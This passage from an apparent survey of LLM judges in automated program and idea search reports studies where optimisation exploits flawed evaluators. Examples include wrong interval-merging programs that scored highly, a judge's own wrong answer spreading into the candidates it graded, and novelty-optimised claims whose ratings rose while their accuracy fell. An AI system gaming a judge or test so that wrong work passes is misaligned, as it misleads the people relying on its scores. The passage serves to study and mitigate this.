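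One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 candidates scored well but were wrong. The winning program merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4, although there is a gap between them. The judge cited the line responsible as a reason for full marks, because it interpreted "touch" to include such intervals. This reading would make sense for whole days, since no day falls between day 2 and day 3. The visible tests contained no such case, so the error did not lower the score.

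Gozel then tried a known defence, in which the judge solves the task itself before seeing any candidates and accepts only those that match its answer. In earlier work that Gozel cites, a judge that saw the candidate while reasoning accepted 72% of wrong answers, while one that committed to its own answer first accepted about 1%. In Gozel's test, the defence had opposite effects on the two tasks where the judge had been misled.

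| Task | Wrong but high-scoring, standard judge | Wrong but high-scoring, judge answers first | Judge's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | Correct |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | Wrong |

On the second task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed durations, so the search produced programs that did the same. In one run, the final candidates scored the same on the hidden tests as the judge's faulty program. The success on the first task may also have been partly luck. When Gozel separately asked the judge to solve that task three times, it succeeded once.

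A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task in all three attempts, and as a judge it was misled by only 4 of 96 candidates. Gozel therefore recommends having a judge solve the task before trusting it to grade others, which cost pennies here. The evidence for this advice is four tasks, two of which showed no problem, with one or two runs per setting. The advice applies only to tasks with answers that code can check, and there is no comparable test of whether a judge can recognize an elegant proof.

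Yang and Shi found a different problem when they optimized for novelty. They had language models propose claims about neural networks, such as that a certain design change helps more under one condition than another. They could check every claim exactly because the claims concerned two benchmarks with complete tables of results. An optimizer then rewrote the procedure for generating claims to raise a judge's ratings for novelty and quality.

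The ratings rose for all three generating models on both benchmarks, but the share of claims that were true fell by between 46% and 68%. The new procedure banned two kinds of claim as obvious to experts, and these were also the kinds most often true. A second judge from another company agreed that the new claims were more novel, though it rated their quality lower. The first judge may therefore have been right about novelty, and the main fault may have been that the score didn't include truth. Yang and Shi caution that they tested only one optimized procedure, from one optimizer run.

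### Evaluators that learn from real results

Researchers can use real results to correct a judge. Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, did this for programs that control a shopping agent in a simulated online store. They evolved a judge on clothing purchases with known rewards, keeping the versions that predicted the rewards most accurately. They then froze the judge and used it to guide the evolution of shopping programs for other products. The true rewards for these purchases stayed hidden until the search ended.

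In one case, an agent bought a rug of the right type, colour and price but the wrong size, for a true reward of 0.83. A judge with a fixed rubric scored the purchase 0.32, while the evolved judge scored it almost exactly 0.83. Starting from an unoptimized program, searches with the evolved judge reached an average true reward of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the fixed rubric and 0.61 when the model that wrote the programs also graded them. The order was the same on new shopping tasks. Each setting had only five runs, and results varied considerably from run to run.

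The evolved judge was a program that combined a language model's assessment with ordinary calculations. On held-out clothing purchases, it predicted rewards just as well with the language model switched off. Evolution had turned much of the judgement into code. The language model still wrote comments, and average rewards were somewhat higher when the search received them.

A frozen judge can become unreliable as the search moves away from the examples it was trained on. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Janus* with a fluorescent protein. They trained a model to predict brightness from examples close to the natural protein, then searched for variants with higher predicted brightness. The predicted score rose to about 5.6, while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

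Their own system, Janus, keeps revising its evaluators. It is meant for problems whose real evaluation, such as a detailed simulation, is too resource-intensive to run on every candidate. A language model reads the task description and writes lightweight programs that predict the outcome. Janus adjusts these programs to fit the real results so far and favors those that best identify the top candidates. It uses the predictions only to decide which candidates to test. A candidate must pass the real evaluation before it can become a parent, so a wrong prediction wastes a test but can't by itself put an exploit into the database.

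Across five engineering tasks, Janus needed on average 59% fewer real evaluations to nearly match the results of a search without predictions. Liu and colleagues also tried having a language model score each candidate directly from a list of earlier results. This did worse than Janus on all five tasks and used about eight times as many tokens per real evaluation. Here too, the model was more useful for writing an evaluator than for scoring candidates directly. Each method had only three runs per task.

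*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) evolves evaluators for another reason. Its candidates are game-playing programs, which can become very good at beating a fixed set of opponents without becoming better players. The evaluator therefore evolves alongside the programs so that the opponents remain a useful test.

Janus and JET depend on a trustworthy source of results, either during the search or beforehand. For qualities such as elegance or readability, that source would probably have to be human ratings. A user would need to collect ratings for programs from different stages of the search, because a judge's scores may match human ratings for early programs but not for later ones.
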